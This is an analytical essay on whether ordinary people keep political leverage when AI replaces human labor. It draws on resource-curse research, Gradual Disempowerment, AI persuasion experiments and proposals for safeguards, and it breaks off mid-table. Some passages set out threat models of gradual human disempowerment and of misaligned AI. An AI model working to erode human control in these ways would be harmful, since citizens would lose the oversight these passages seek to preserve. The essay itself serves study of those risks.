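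The elite may also fail to act as one group. Its members would compete for land, energy and control of the government, and some might seek public support against the others. Carvalho acknowledges that citizens may have to rely on such rivalries to get the policies that would protect them. These include competition law that limits how much of the economy any person or company controls, and choosing some legislators and minor officials by lot, as ancient Athens did, so that an elite would find it harder to select them in advance. People chosen by lot may know less about government than professional politicians, but Carvalho thinks this will matter less when AI can supply the expertise.

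Carvalho briefly mentions the samurai, Japan's hereditary warriors, whose history tests part of the argument. They lost their military value when peasants with modern rifles could defeat them. The government introduced conscription in 1873, and by 1876 it had replaced the samurai's stipends with bonds and banned most of them from wearing swords in public. Some rebelled in 1877, and the conscript army crushed them. Inflation then wiped out much of the bonds' value.

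The samurai lost their privileges within a few years of losing their usefulness, and their compensation lost value. But the government did not leave them to die, and many found work as officials, teachers and police officers. Former samurai also ran the government that abolished their class. Rifles had reduced the state's need for samurai but increased its need for peasants, so it still depended on a large part of its population. AI-controlled weapons might not make the state depend on any new group of people.

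## Governments that do not depend on their citizens' taxes

A government that no longer needs its citizens as soldiers or officials may still need their money. In the 2025 fiscal year, the US federal government raised about $5.2 trillion. About half came from individual income tax, a third from payroll taxes and 9% from corporate income tax. Most of the individual income tax fell on pay, though some fell on investment income. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, personal income taxes and social security contributions each supply roughly a quarter of tax revenue. Taxes on goods and services supply almost a third, and people pay much of that out of their wages too.

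If AI did most work, these taxes would bring in less, and governments would have to raise more from the companies that own or use AI. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that governments would then lose their reason to invest in people, as some oil-rich states have.

### From tax revenue to neglect

According to this argument, states look after ordinary people because they bring in tax revenue and can threaten a government's hold on power by voting or revolting. A state that depends on taxes gains when its citizens become more productive, so it builds schools and roads, enforces property rights and pays for a safety net that lets people take risks. Educated people with secure rights can then demand more from the state.

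Suppose a government spends $20,000 training a worker, who then earns $2,000 more a year for 40 years. At a tax rate of 30%, the government gets back $600 a year, or $24,000 in total (ignoring interest). If AI can do the same work and the training raises pay by only $200 a year, the government gets back $2,400 and loses money on the training.

Companies would supply the revenue instead. According to *The Intelligence Curse*, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average OECD state's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine suggest that the curse will be taking hold when rich countries' revenue looks more like that of Norway or Saudi Arabia. Governments would cut spending that no longer earned a return. Parents might still want human teachers, for example, but the state would have no financial reason to fund schools. Competition would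 add to the pressure, because a country that taxed AI heavily to support its people could fall behind others.

Drago and Laine expect this curse to be stronger than the one oil brings. Oil states still need people to run the army and the bureaucracy, and they have to prepare for the day the oil runs out. AI could replace soldiers and officials as well, and it doesn't run out.

The argument holds only if AI replaces nearly all workers, the profits reach the government, and money matters more to the government than votes do. The last condition is doubtful for democracies, which spend heavily on pensioners, partly because pensioners vote. Drago and Laine accept that strong democratic institutions can break the curse, so their prediction is mainly about countries where those institutions are weak or fail.

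### Taxation and representation

A rentier state gets most of its revenue from natural resources rather than from taxes on its citizens' work. Rent here means the profit from selling something for far more than it costs to produce. The economist Hussein Mahdavy gave the term "rentier state" its modern meaning in 1970, in a study of Iran. Hazem Beblawi later added that the money comes from foreigners and goes straight to the state, and that only a few people are needed to earn it.

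*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) describes several ways oil income could keep a government undemocratic. The government can keep taxes low, so people have less reason to ask what it does with their money. It can buy support with jobs and subsidies, and it can pay for more police and soldiers. Growth based on oil may also fail to bring the social changes, such as wider education, that often come before democracy.

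The argument about taxes comes from the history of England and France, where rulers who needed money had to bargain with the people who had it. Robert Bates and Da-Hsiang Donald Lien argued in 1985 that rulers conceded most to taxpayers who could hide or move their property, because force alone would not collect much from them. The political scientist John Waterbury doubted that this applied to the Middle East, where heavy taxes had led to revolts, especially in the countryside, but not to pressure for democracy.

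### Whether oil keeps governments undemocratic

Ross tested the theory on data from 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters were more authoritarian, even outside the Middle East. But countries with oil differ from those without it in many other ways, including their histories, and a statistical comparison can't account for all of them.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to solve this problem in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) by comparing each country with itself over time, using data going back as far as 1800. If oil causes authoritarianism, Venezuela should have become less democratic as its oil income rose. They looked at 53 countries that relied on natural resources. As resource income rose, democracy fell in 8 of them, rose in 19, and showed no clear pattern in 26. Their statistical tests, some of which covered 163 countries, found no general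 tendency for resources to cause authoritarianism.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and concluded that the curse exists but began only around 1980. Before the 1970s, a few foreign companies controlled most of the oil trade and kept much of the profit. Governments then took over the industry, and by one estimate their share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil income became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil income became democratic at more than twice the rate of those with it.

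Andersen and Ross also objected to comparing oil countries only with their own pasts. Many oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil became much more democratic over the same period. Oil may therefore have held back even the states that became more democratic, which would make their gains weak evidence against the curse.

The size of oil income's effect on democracy is uncertain. Andersen and Ross estimate that an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years if the effect began in 1980, but by 4.7 points if it began in 1984. Even among oil producers after 1984, oil explains only about 3% of the variation in democracy scores.

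*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. A year of higher oil prices seems to have little effect on democracy, but decades of high oil income help autocrats survive, perhaps because they can save money for bad years. Ross is a party to the dispute, but the review also cites another researcher's analysis, which combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil has a negative effect on democracy.

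In *The Institutions Curse*, Menaldo (2016) replied that the causation runs the other way. Governments with weak institutions can't build a modern economy, so they turn to oil and minerals. This would explain why badly governed countries depend on oil, but it doesn't explain as well why they produce so much of it. Ross cites studies in which conflict and undemocratic government reduced exploration, because companies are reluctant to invest where they might lose everything.

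Later studies have not settled the matter. Data on oil states are often missing, and most researchers drop the affected countries or years. Lall (2017), in *The Missing Dimension of the Political Resource Curse Debate*, estimated the missing values instead and found that the results of several competing studies then agreed that there is a curse, but only since governments nationalized their oil industries. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, used other measures of democracy and found no robust long-run effect. *New evidence on the oil democracy nexus* covers 100 developing countries from 1935 to 2014, and its result depends on which other factors it controls for.

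The evidence that oil keeps autocrats in power is stronger than the evidence that it destroys democracies. Ross reports mixed results for democracies, with some studies finding that oil makes them more stable. University of Sussex's *Resource curse or resource blessing* describes research in which leaders lasted longer after a large oil discovery because they could spend more on the army and tax people less. The same research found no significant effect on their chances in elections. Guyana began pumping large amounts of oil in 2019, and Swenson and Schmoll's *Ballots over Barrels* found that it had not transformed politics there in the way the theory predicts.

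This matters for AI because several of the countries that stand to earn the most from it are established democracies. The history of oil gives more reason to expect AI revenue to strengthen an authoritarian government than to turn a democratic one authoritarian.

### Whether people demand more when they pay

Experiments can test one part of the theory, that taxation itself makes people hold their government to account. Laura Paler ran one, discussed in Ross's 2015 review, with 1,863 villagers in the Blora district of Indonesia. Villagers led to think about taxes monitored their officials more, but those led to think about a windfall did not.

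Jonathan Weigel studied tax collection in Kananga, a city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The government sent property tax collectors to neighborhoods chosen at random from 356. The share of owners there who paid rose from 0.1% to 11.6%. The share of residents who attended town hall meetings or submitted evaluations of the government rose by about 5 percentage points, or nearly a third. Most owners in the taxed neighborhoods still didn't pay, so being asked to pay may matter as well as paying.

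*Oil and aid revenue produce equal demands for accountability as taxes in Ghana and Uganda* (de la Cuesta and colleagues, 2019) found that people in those countries were as willing to act over the misuse of oil money as over the misuse of taxes. If citizens regard revenue from AI as theirs, they may watch how the government spends it even if they pay no tax themselves.

These experiments measure what people ask for, not whether they get it. Taxpayers can withhold money, at some risk, while people who receive payments have nothing to withhold. The taxation effect could therefore disappear even if people cared just as much about how their government behaved.

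### Norway and the quality of institutions

Norway is the usual example of a country that avoided the resource curse. It found oil in 1969, after more than sixty years as an independent democracy with an honest bureaucracy, working courts and a critical press. It put much of the income into a national fund, which was worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, when Drago and Laine wrote. Equatorial Guinea, by contrast, began producing oil on a large scale in the 1990s under a dictator who had ruled since 1979. His circle took most of the money, and most people remained poor.

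Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2006), in *Institutions and the Resource Curse*, tested whether institutions explain such differences in 87 countries. They scored each country's institutions from 0 to 1, based on the rule of law, the quality of the bureaucracy, corruption, and the risk that the government would seize property or break contracts. They then estimated how resource exports affected economic growth between 1965 and 1990:

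effect on growth = −14.34 + 15.40 × institutional quality

The effect is proportional to the share of resource exports in national income. If that share is 20%, a country with a score of 0.3 grows about 1.9 percentage points a year more slowly than a similar country without resources, and a country with a score of 0.6 grows about 1 point more slowly. The effect disappears at a score of 0.93. Only 15 of the 87 countries scored that high, including Norway, Australia, Canada and the United States.

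Mehlum and colleagues explain the result with a model in which people with business talent either produce things or try to grab a share of the resource income, for example by lobbying for licenses. Let λ be the amount of resource income that a producer gets for each dollar that a grabber gets. If λ is 0, grabbers take everything, and if it is 1, grabbing has no advantage. Everyone chooses to produce if

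λ ≥ R / (R + P)

R is resource income and P is the total profit from production when everyone produces. Institutions are good enough when λ is at least 0.1 if R is 10 and P is 90, but λ has to be at least 0.9 if R is 90 and P is 10. So institutions that can manage a modest amount of oil might fail if income from AI became most of the economy and people could gain more by competing for it than by producing anything else.

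The study measures growth, not democracy. It also can't fully rule out that growth improved institutions, though Mehlum and colleagues cite other research suggesting that this doesn't explain the result.

Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, compared the democracy score of each of 12 countries with that of a weighted mix of countries that had previously followed a similar path but had no comparable oil shock. After a country's oil discoveries peaked, its score was on average 8% lower than its comparison group's. India and Colombia, which were already quite democratic, showed no significant change. Twelve countries are too few to show that democracy protected those two, but the result fits the pattern in larger studies.

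Strong institutions can also fail later. Venezuela was a democracy for four decades while it lived largely off oil, before its elected leaders dismantled the checks on their power. Norway's experience also doesn't show what happens when people lose their economic role, because Norwegians still work and the state gets about 70% of its revenue from sources other than oil.

### Paying people without giving them a say

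Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income between 1995 and 2014, slightly more than $8,000 per person a year, and each had a single autocratic ruler throughout that period. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare child mortality in the two countries. Deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Omanis became much healthier and better off, but they could not vote their ruler out. Eibl and Hertog attribute the Omani government's generosity to the threat of revolt.

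Kuwait shows that a good income does little to protect political rights. Most working Kuwaitis have government jobs, and Kuwaitis pay no income tax. For decades they elected the most powerful parliament in the Gulf. In May 2024 the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years, while the jobs and subsidies continued.

In Qatar, foreigners make up about 95% of the workforce, so most of the economy would stop if they stayed at home. But they have no vote, the law severely restricts strikes, and the government can deport them. Qatari citizens receive much more from the state, though they do much less of the work. Being economically necessary therefore doesn't by itself give people political power.

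### How far AI resembles oil

A government can lose its AI industry more easily than its oil. Oil stays in the ground whatever a government does to its courts and schools, and extracting it takes few workers. An AI company needs advanced chips, most of which come from Taiwan, as well as large amounts of electricity, customers who can pay, and courts that protect its contracts and software. If a government becomes too greedy or unpredictable, the company can move its staff and models abroad, though not its data centers.

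A government that depended on AI companies for revenue would have reasons to maintain power grids, courts and property rights. These also benefit ordinary people, but the government could provide them without funding schools for everyone or holding fair elections. If rulers concede most to taxpayers who can move their wealth, as Bates and Lien argued, the companies would gain the political influence that taxpayers once won. Bargaining between rulers and mobile taxpayers may be a closer parallel than the oil state, whose ruler can own the oil company outright.

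People have some leverage now because AI companies need customers, and many of these companies sell to the public or to businesses that do. But Drago and Laine argue that companies could increasingly sell to one another, to governments and to a few rich owners. That shift is possible, but it would take much longer than automating office work, and consumption tax revenue would fall as it happened.

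The history of oil also suggests that it matters who receives the profits. Andersen and Ross found no resource curse while foreign companies kept much of the oil money. AI's profits now go mainly to private companies in a few countries. A government has to tax or take over those companies before it can fund itself from their profits, and most governments have no such companies to tax.

In the table, every government taxes labor income at 40% and capital income at 15%.

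| Economy | Labor income | Capital income | Revenue | Part from labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60 | 40 | 30 | 80% |
| AI companies are at home | 30 | 270 | 52.5 | 23% |
| AI companies are abroad | 30 | 40 | 18 | 67% |

If the AI companies are at home, government revenue rises by three-quarters, while labor's share of it falls from 80% to 23%. Drago and Laine fear this case because the government can afford to be generous but has less need to be. If the AI companies are abroad, the government still gets two-thirds of its revenue from its people's work, so it has a strong reason to want them employed. But it has 40% less to spend on them, and it may have to cut schools and pensions unless it can tax the foreign AI that its businesses use.

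## Whether votes, courts and norms hold without economic leverage

Citizens keep the vote even if the government no longer needs their work or their taxes. Whether the vote would still protect them depends on why governments honor it now. In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht compares three views of what would happen to political rights if AI did nearly all human work. On the "thin veneer" view, rights reflect a balance of leverage and won't outlast it. On the "deep utopia" view, people share more as they get richer, so the poor won't need leverage. Leicht favors a "thick veneer" view, in which institutions keep working for some time and then decay, and people without leverage can't rebuild them.

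### Rights as a cover for leverage

If governments granted votes and welfare because people could strike or revolt, that reason disappears when people can do neither. Leicht points out that spending power wouldn't replace the lost leverage. Suppose a government taxes an AI company $100 and gives the money to a citizen, who spends it on the company's services. The citizen can threaten a boycott, but the company would do at least as well if the government ended both the payment and the tax.

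The removal of the Cherokee from the American Southeast is close to what this view predicts. The Cherokee had treaties with the United States, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their land. Georgia ignored the ruling. In 1838 federal troops drove most of the Cherokee west, and thousands died. The settlers wanted Cherokee land but had little need for Cherokee labor, and the Cherokee could not vote the officials responsible out of office.

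### Generosity that grows with wealth

Yet rich countries spend far more on people who don't work than on their armies. Public social spending, which includes pensions, health care and support for disabled people, rose from less than 10% of national output in the early twentieth century to between 15% and 35% today. Barnett and colleagues, who work at Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all jobs, expect this spending to keep rising as AI makes countries richer. They compare the end of work to the end of child labor. Once machines made children's work unnecessary, families and governments sent children to school instead of leaving them to starve.

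Barnett and colleagues doubt that the rich could stop redistribution, because if the rich were that powerful, they would already have abolished progressive income taxes. They calculate that if the US economy and its tax revenue grew tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year.

Paying that much to about 270 million adults would cost some $40 trillion a year. Ten times current federal revenue, or $52 trillion, would cover it, but the payments would take more than three-quarters of that revenue, while Social Security takes about 30% of revenue now. The government would have to keep choosing these payments over almost everything else it could buy.

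Leicht concedes that the trend toward redistribution is hard to dispute. It continued even as armies shrank and relied more on technology, which should have weakened ordinary people's leverage. He is less convinced that a good life will become so cheap that supporting everyone costs almost nothing. A coal miner's standard of living in 1900 would cost very little today, but nobody sells it, because products change as countries get richer. Some services also stay expensive.

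The history also doesn't show whether social spending grew out of generosity or because workers had leverage, since it grew while governments needed workers and more of those workers were getting the vote. The schools that replaced child labor also trained future taxpayers, and the rich failed to abolish income taxes while they still depended on everyone else's work. The trend continued when armies shrank and might continue after automation, but nobody has seen whether it would if workers were no longer needed.

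### Institutions that decay

Leicht's own view is that people support welfare because most of them work, face similar risks of illness and job loss, and can imagine needing help themselves. If a few people owned the AI economy and everyone else lived on payments, the owners would have less reason to see themselves in the recipients. They might resent how recipients spent the money or prefer to spend it on something else. Leicht expects that payments would be cut gradually, that recipients would be told to be grateful for what remained, and that no strike or boycott could reverse the cuts.

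The history of Black Americans' voting rights tests the claim that people need leverage to rebuild an institution. The Fifteenth Amendment banned racial discrimination in voting in 1870. After federal troops stopped protecting Black voters, Southern states used poll taxes, literacy tests and violence to keep them from voting. In Louisiana, the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to 1,342 in 1904. Congress did not pass an effective law to enforce the amendment until 1965.

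The campaign for that law relied on economic leverage as well as the wording of the amendment. In Montgomery, Alabama, Black passengers, who were most of the bus company's customers, stayed off the buses for over a year until a court ended segregated seating. Mass protest and the votes of Black Americans in the North added political pressure. This supports Leicht's claim about rebuilding. But Southern landowners had depended on Black labor throughout, and that dependence had not protected Black people's right to vote. Qatar likewise needs its foreign workers, and this has not won them the vote.

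### What people receive when they don't work

Pensioners seem to be the best evidence that people can do well without leverage from work. They have votes, they paid into the system while they worked, and they are the parents and grandparents of other voters. Other groups have only some of these advantages, so the groups can be compared.

In July 2024, the British government withdrew a winter heating payment from about 10 million pensioners. After heavy losses in local elections the next spring, it restored the payment to about 9 million. In between, the same government announced a cut in foreign aid from 0.5% of national income to 0.3%, and that cut went ahead. The foreigners who depended on the aid could not vote in British elections. Many voters also felt closer to British pensioners than to people abroad, which may explain part of the difference, but the timing of the reversal suggests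 that the elections mattered.

Past contributions also help people secure benefits. In early 2026, the average retired American worker received about $2,070 a month from Social Security, which workers fund through payroll taxes. Supplemental Security Income, a program for poor people who are elderly or disabled, paid an individual at most $994. It also excluded anyone with more than $2,000 in savings, a limit that had not changed since 1989. Both groups can vote, but people see Social Security as earned. Retired workers are also much more numerous, so their votes may explain part of the difference.

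Contributions don't create a firm legal claim, however. Ephram Nestor, a Bulgarian immigrant, paid Social Security taxes for 19 years and began to draw a pension in 1955. The government deported him the next year because he had once belonged to the Communist Party, and it stopped his pension. Congress had singled out a group that few voters would defend, and the Supreme Court upheld the cutoff in 1960, ruling that workers have no property right to their benefits.

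Family ties can win children public support without votes or economic contributions. Every rich country pays for their schooling. But Congress let a temporary 2021 increase in payments to American parents lapse after a year. Child poverty, counting government benefits, had fallen to 5.2% and then rose to 12.4%, partly because other pandemic aid also ended. The program was easier to end than a pension, even though parents can vote with their children's interests in mind.

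Recipients of foreign aid usually have none of the three advantages. The United States began paying for HIV treatment abroad on a large scale in 2003 and kept alive millions of people who could offer little in return. So generosity toward people without leverage can last for decades. In 2025, however, the government canceled about five-sixths of the programs run by its main aid agency, USAID, within weeks. Foreign aid was only about 1% of federal spending. Leicht takes the cuts as evidence that a payment isn't safe just because it is small and does a lot of good.

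These cases suggest that votes protect benefits best, and that contributions and family ties make voters more willing to defend those benefits. They don't show that votes would be enough in a fully automated economy. Today's pensioners live in countries that still need workers, and those workers support pensions partly because they expect to draw one. The first people to lose their jobs to AI would resemble pensioners because they would have paid taxes for decades. Their grandchildren might never have paid any, so other people might come to see the grandchildren's income as charity. This fits the thick-veneer view better than either of the others.

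### How one loss leads to another

The aid cuts took away a benefit by open decision, but people might also lose influence without anyone deciding to take it away. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Economies and governments also depend on people's work, so they fail if they treat people too badly. AI would remove the second reason, and Kulveit and colleagues expect this to weaken the deliberate controls as well.

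Consumers' choices first lose influence when their incomes fall. Household spending makes up about 70% of US output, so companies mostly produce what households want. If wages fall and nothing replaces them, companies will have less reason to do so. People may still be able to buy more than they can now, but they would have less influence over where land, energy and investment go.

Elections could continue but decide less. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean, until neither they nor voters understood the laws well enough to change them. In an interview, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, which studies advanced AI, makes a similar prediction about elections and courts. Some powers already exist only on paper. The British monarch, for example, can legally refuse to approve a law, but none has done so since 1708.

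A loss in one area can then speed up losses in another. Suppose AI replaces most office workers. The companies that gain can spend more on lobbying against limits on automation, and if they succeed, they gain more. The displaced workers turn to the government for income. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this doesn't solve the problem, because a government that pays everyone's living costs has leverage over them.

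Competition makes it harder to keep people in charge, because a company that does may lose business to one that doesn't. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) finds that large-scale automation of work and rising inequality are the main threats to democracies. Automation also erodes strengths that once helped democracies outperform dictatorships.

Critics have disputed both who would lose power and whether people would let it happen. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people could lose influence but argues that not everyone would, because some people will own the AI systems and collect the income. It adds that a few dozen leaders of governments and companies could ask honest AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and would have strong reasons to cooperate to prevent it. The essay guesses that all humans losing power, even though AI does what people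 want, is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

That is a reasonable objection to the most extreme prediction in *Gradual Disempowerment*, but most citizens lose the ability to bargain whether power passes to AI systems or to the owners of those systems.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only changes that reinforce one another and leave out those that would slow the process. In their account, society drifts toward disaster "without meaningful opposition." People have historically organized against technologies that threatened them, and Jedlička expects the prospect of advanced AI to cause major conflict before the technology arrives. This is a good reason to doubt that the outcome is inevitable. But resistance works best while employers and governments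 still need the people who resist, so it matters whether the conflict comes early enough.

### Whether AI can change how people vote

A vote protects people's interests only if they can judge what those interests are. Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, models an elite that needs majority support for its policies and can pay to change people's opinions. Each further change in public opinion costs more than the last, and the elite will buy a majority if the total cost is less than what it gains from getting the policy it wants.

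Suppose H is 1 and a shift of x costs kx², where a lower k means cheaper persuasion. The largest shift worth paying for is then 1/√k.

| Cost level (k) | Cost of shifting 10% of the public | Largest worthwhile shift | Opposition large enough to be safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 10 points | over 60% |
| 25 | 0.25 | 20 points | over 70% |
| 4 | 0.04 | 50 points | none |

An elite that doesn't know what it will want next year has a further reason to interfere with public opinion. If 90% of people agree with it today, reversing their opinion later would be expensive, whereas a small push in either direction is enough when the public is evenly split. Kunievsky finds that a single elite therefore tends to move opinion toward an even split, and does so faster as persuasion gets cheaper.

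In the model, when two opposed elites take turns in power, each also wants to push public opinion far enough that the other would find it too hard to reverse. This can make the public more united, but around whatever the last winner preferred. The model doesn't specify whether an elite's aims are selfish, and it leaves out journalists, friends and campaigners who might argue back at the same time.

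The result depends on whether AI makes persuasion cheap. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had either an AI model or a person try to change people's minds about British political issues in conversation. The AI shifted opinions by about 13 percentage points compared with a neutral chat. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted them by 8.3 points, although they were paid to prepare and could win cash prizes. Among people who initially disagreed, 48% of those who talked to the AI came to agree with it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a person.

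Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from writing more, and faster. It answered almost instantly with about 294 words, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money.

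*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven AI models on more than 19,000 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But participants in such studies agree to talk with the AI and usually finish the conversation, while most voters ignore a campaign's messages.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For some, it quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This changed support for the policy by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

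The two experiments are compatible. AI can be very persuasive when people argue with it, but they rarely do, and a chatbot has few chances to bring up a policy unprompted. If 40% of voters used a biased chatbot and the 1-point effect carried over to their votes, the national result would move by 0.4 points. That could decide a very close election but would not reverse a large majority. The study covered only one policy, and a company that also controlled people's news and entertainment would have more chances to promote a policy.

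AI has shown little sign of changing elections so far. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence that AI's success at persuading people in studies carries over to the real world. Linch (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings but (probably) not in the world*, but warns that persuasion is hard to measure. American campaigns are nonetheless using AI to exchange text messages with voters, sometimes to persuade them (CBS News, *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2026).

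*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that telling people a chatbot intended to persuade them made it less persuasive on all 60 British policy issues tested, by at least 2 points on each. A law could require such warnings, and election regulators could fine campaigns that left them out. Such a law would be less effective against a foreign government, or against a ruling party that controlled the regulator.

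### What governments can make AI companies do

Voters may not need economic leverage over AI companies if they control a government that has power over those companies. For example, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models on June 12, 2026. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of one of its own models at the government's request.

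An executive order that month had called for a voluntary system in which companies would let the government examine their best models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not require a license. The Lawfare analysis argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice, though Congress never passed a law to create one.

This is good evidence that AI companies still have to obey a determined government, because their staff, offices and many of their data centers are within its reach. But the order gave power to the executive branch, and a president could use it to keep a dangerous model off the market, to favor a friendly company, or to demand help with surveillance. Citizens benefit only if they can find out how officials use this power and remove those who misuse it. In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information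 on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration would not release details of the system.

A government's power to withdraw an AI model could also weaken. It can withdraw a model with little disruption while its own offices run without it. But if one company's AI processed its taxes, managed its hospitals and defended its networks, withdrawing that AI would shut down much of the state. This would worsen the government's outside option, and the company could ask for more in return. The government could preserve its position by buying from several suppliers and keeping enough trained staff to switch between them, though this would cost more every year.

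### Safeguards and who enforces them

People could use the leverage they have now to secure rights that are hard to remove later. The obvious place for such rights is a constitution, since ordinary laws are easy to ignore or repeal. In 2015, for example, Britain passed a law requiring the government to spend 0.7% of national income on foreign aid. If the government missed the target, it only had to explain itself to Parliament, and nobody could take it to court. It cut aid below the target in 2021.

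An amendment to the US Constitution needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so 13 states can block one. Requiring several bodies to agree matters because one party can control a single body. In Hungary in 2010, one party won two-thirds of the seats in parliament with 53% of the vote, and those seats were enough to replace the constitution. But high barriers also make mistakes hard to correct. Nobody knows what a good income will be in 2050, so it would be safer to entrench the rights to vote, sue the government and see how it spends money than to entrench a payment of a fixed size.

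Courts would have to enforce these rights, but they depend on others to carry out their rulings. In 2015, Greece's highest administrative court found that the government had broken the constitution by cutting pensions three years earlier. In 2020, the government repaid pensioners eleven months' worth of the cuts. When Arkansas defied a court order to admit Black students to a Little Rock school in 1957, President Eisenhower had to send soldiers to enforce it. A ruling has much less effect if the president sides with those who defy it.

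If AI systems replaced the officials who carry out court orders, whoever could change the systems' instructions could overrule the courts. Judges would need their own technical staff to check whether an agency's systems had complied, and a budget that the agency couldn't cut. Even then, they would need someone outside the government, such as the company that hosts the systems, to obey the court when it disagreed with the government.

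Another safeguard is to reserve some decisions, such as declaring war, changing election rules and setting the national budget, for elected people. Kulveit and colleagues support requiring human oversight but expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more money or speed companies and governments lose by following such a rule, the more they gain by getting around it. A legislature might also keep the final vote but approve whatever its AI advisers proposed. Kulveit and colleagues suggest giving people AI delegates that argue for their interests. Opposition parties and citizens' groups would then need advisers that the government didn't control.

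Running elections may be the easiest function to reserve for humans, because officials have automated little of it. *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* (2026) finds that election offices have made only limited use of AI. In many countries, thousands of local people still check registrations and count ballots, and rival parties can watch them. Having people do this work costs little and doesn't put a country at a disadvantage against its rivals.

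*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people will have time to understand a gradual problem and better AI to help them respond. This is a good reason to wait before adopting the more expensive safeguards if people can see the danger and reverse it. But Leicht worries that institutions would appear to work well for years after people had lost the ability to repair them, so there would be few warnings to act on.

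Governments could partly address this by passing laws now that take effect only if automation reaches a set level. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of national output, how many major corporate decisions AI makes, and how complex new laws have become. A legislature could tie stronger protections to measures like these. An independent body would have to do the measuring, because a government that wanted to avoid the protections could otherwise change the statistics.

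Leicht would also slow automation where it is outpacing institutions, by giving companies reasons to keep people in important roles and by supporting tools that make workers more productive. He opposes halting AI research because he expects large benefits from it and thinks a ban would fail politically. But he argues that most people could fairly object to automation so fast that they lose their leverage before they get anything dependable in return.

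## Owning a share of AI income

If AI moves income from workers to owners of capital, people could replace lost wages by becoming owners, but this would not necessarily restore their bargaining power. A company may have to stop production if its staff walk out, but if someone with a millionth of its shares sells them, another investor buys them and production continues.

### Who owns capital now

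Most Americans would start with very little stock. In the second quarter of 2026, the richest 1% of households held 50.9% of shares and mutual funds and the poorer half held 0.6%, according to International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026). The top 1%'s holdings were worth nearly $33 trillion, which implies a total of about $65 trillion. Split equally, that would be about $240,000 for each of 270 million adults, but the poorer half has less than $6,000 per household.

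Retirement accounts spread ownership more widely, but not to everyone. The table combines first-quarter 2026 data from the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026) and its *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements* (2026), which covers accounts such as 401(k)s.

| Households, by wealth | Shares and mutual funds | Retirement accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 10% | 87.3% | 55.3% |
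| Next 40% | 11.6% | 39.5% |
| Poorer half | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The Federal Reserve figure of 1.1% for the poorer half comes from an earlier data release than the 0.6% figure, so the difference isn't good evidence that these households sold shares. The long decline of the middle group is clearer, with its portion of shares and mutual funds falling from 21.2% in 2002 to 11.6%.

Rising share prices have helped the richest most. *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (Axios, 2026) reported that stocks made up a record 33% of household wealth at the end of 2025, after an AI-driven rally. But *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025* (Beren, 2026) reported that only 19.0% of families owned stocks directly that year, and that their typical holding was $30,000. If that holding paid 4% a year, it would bring in $1,200.

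Ownership of AI companies can be even narrower. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation received about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%, while employees and other investors held the rest. People whose pension funds own Microsoft shares therefore have a small indirect stake in OpenAI but no say in how it is run.

### What different kinds of ownership allow

Governments could spread AI income in several ways, which give people very different powers.

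| Arrangement | Source of the money | Who controls it | What people can withhold | Who could take it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash payments | Taxes | Legislature | Nothing | Legislature, in any budget |
| Public wealth fund | Profits from the fund's investments | Managers under government rules | Nothing individually; the fund can vote or sell its shares | Legislature, by cutting payments or spending the fund |
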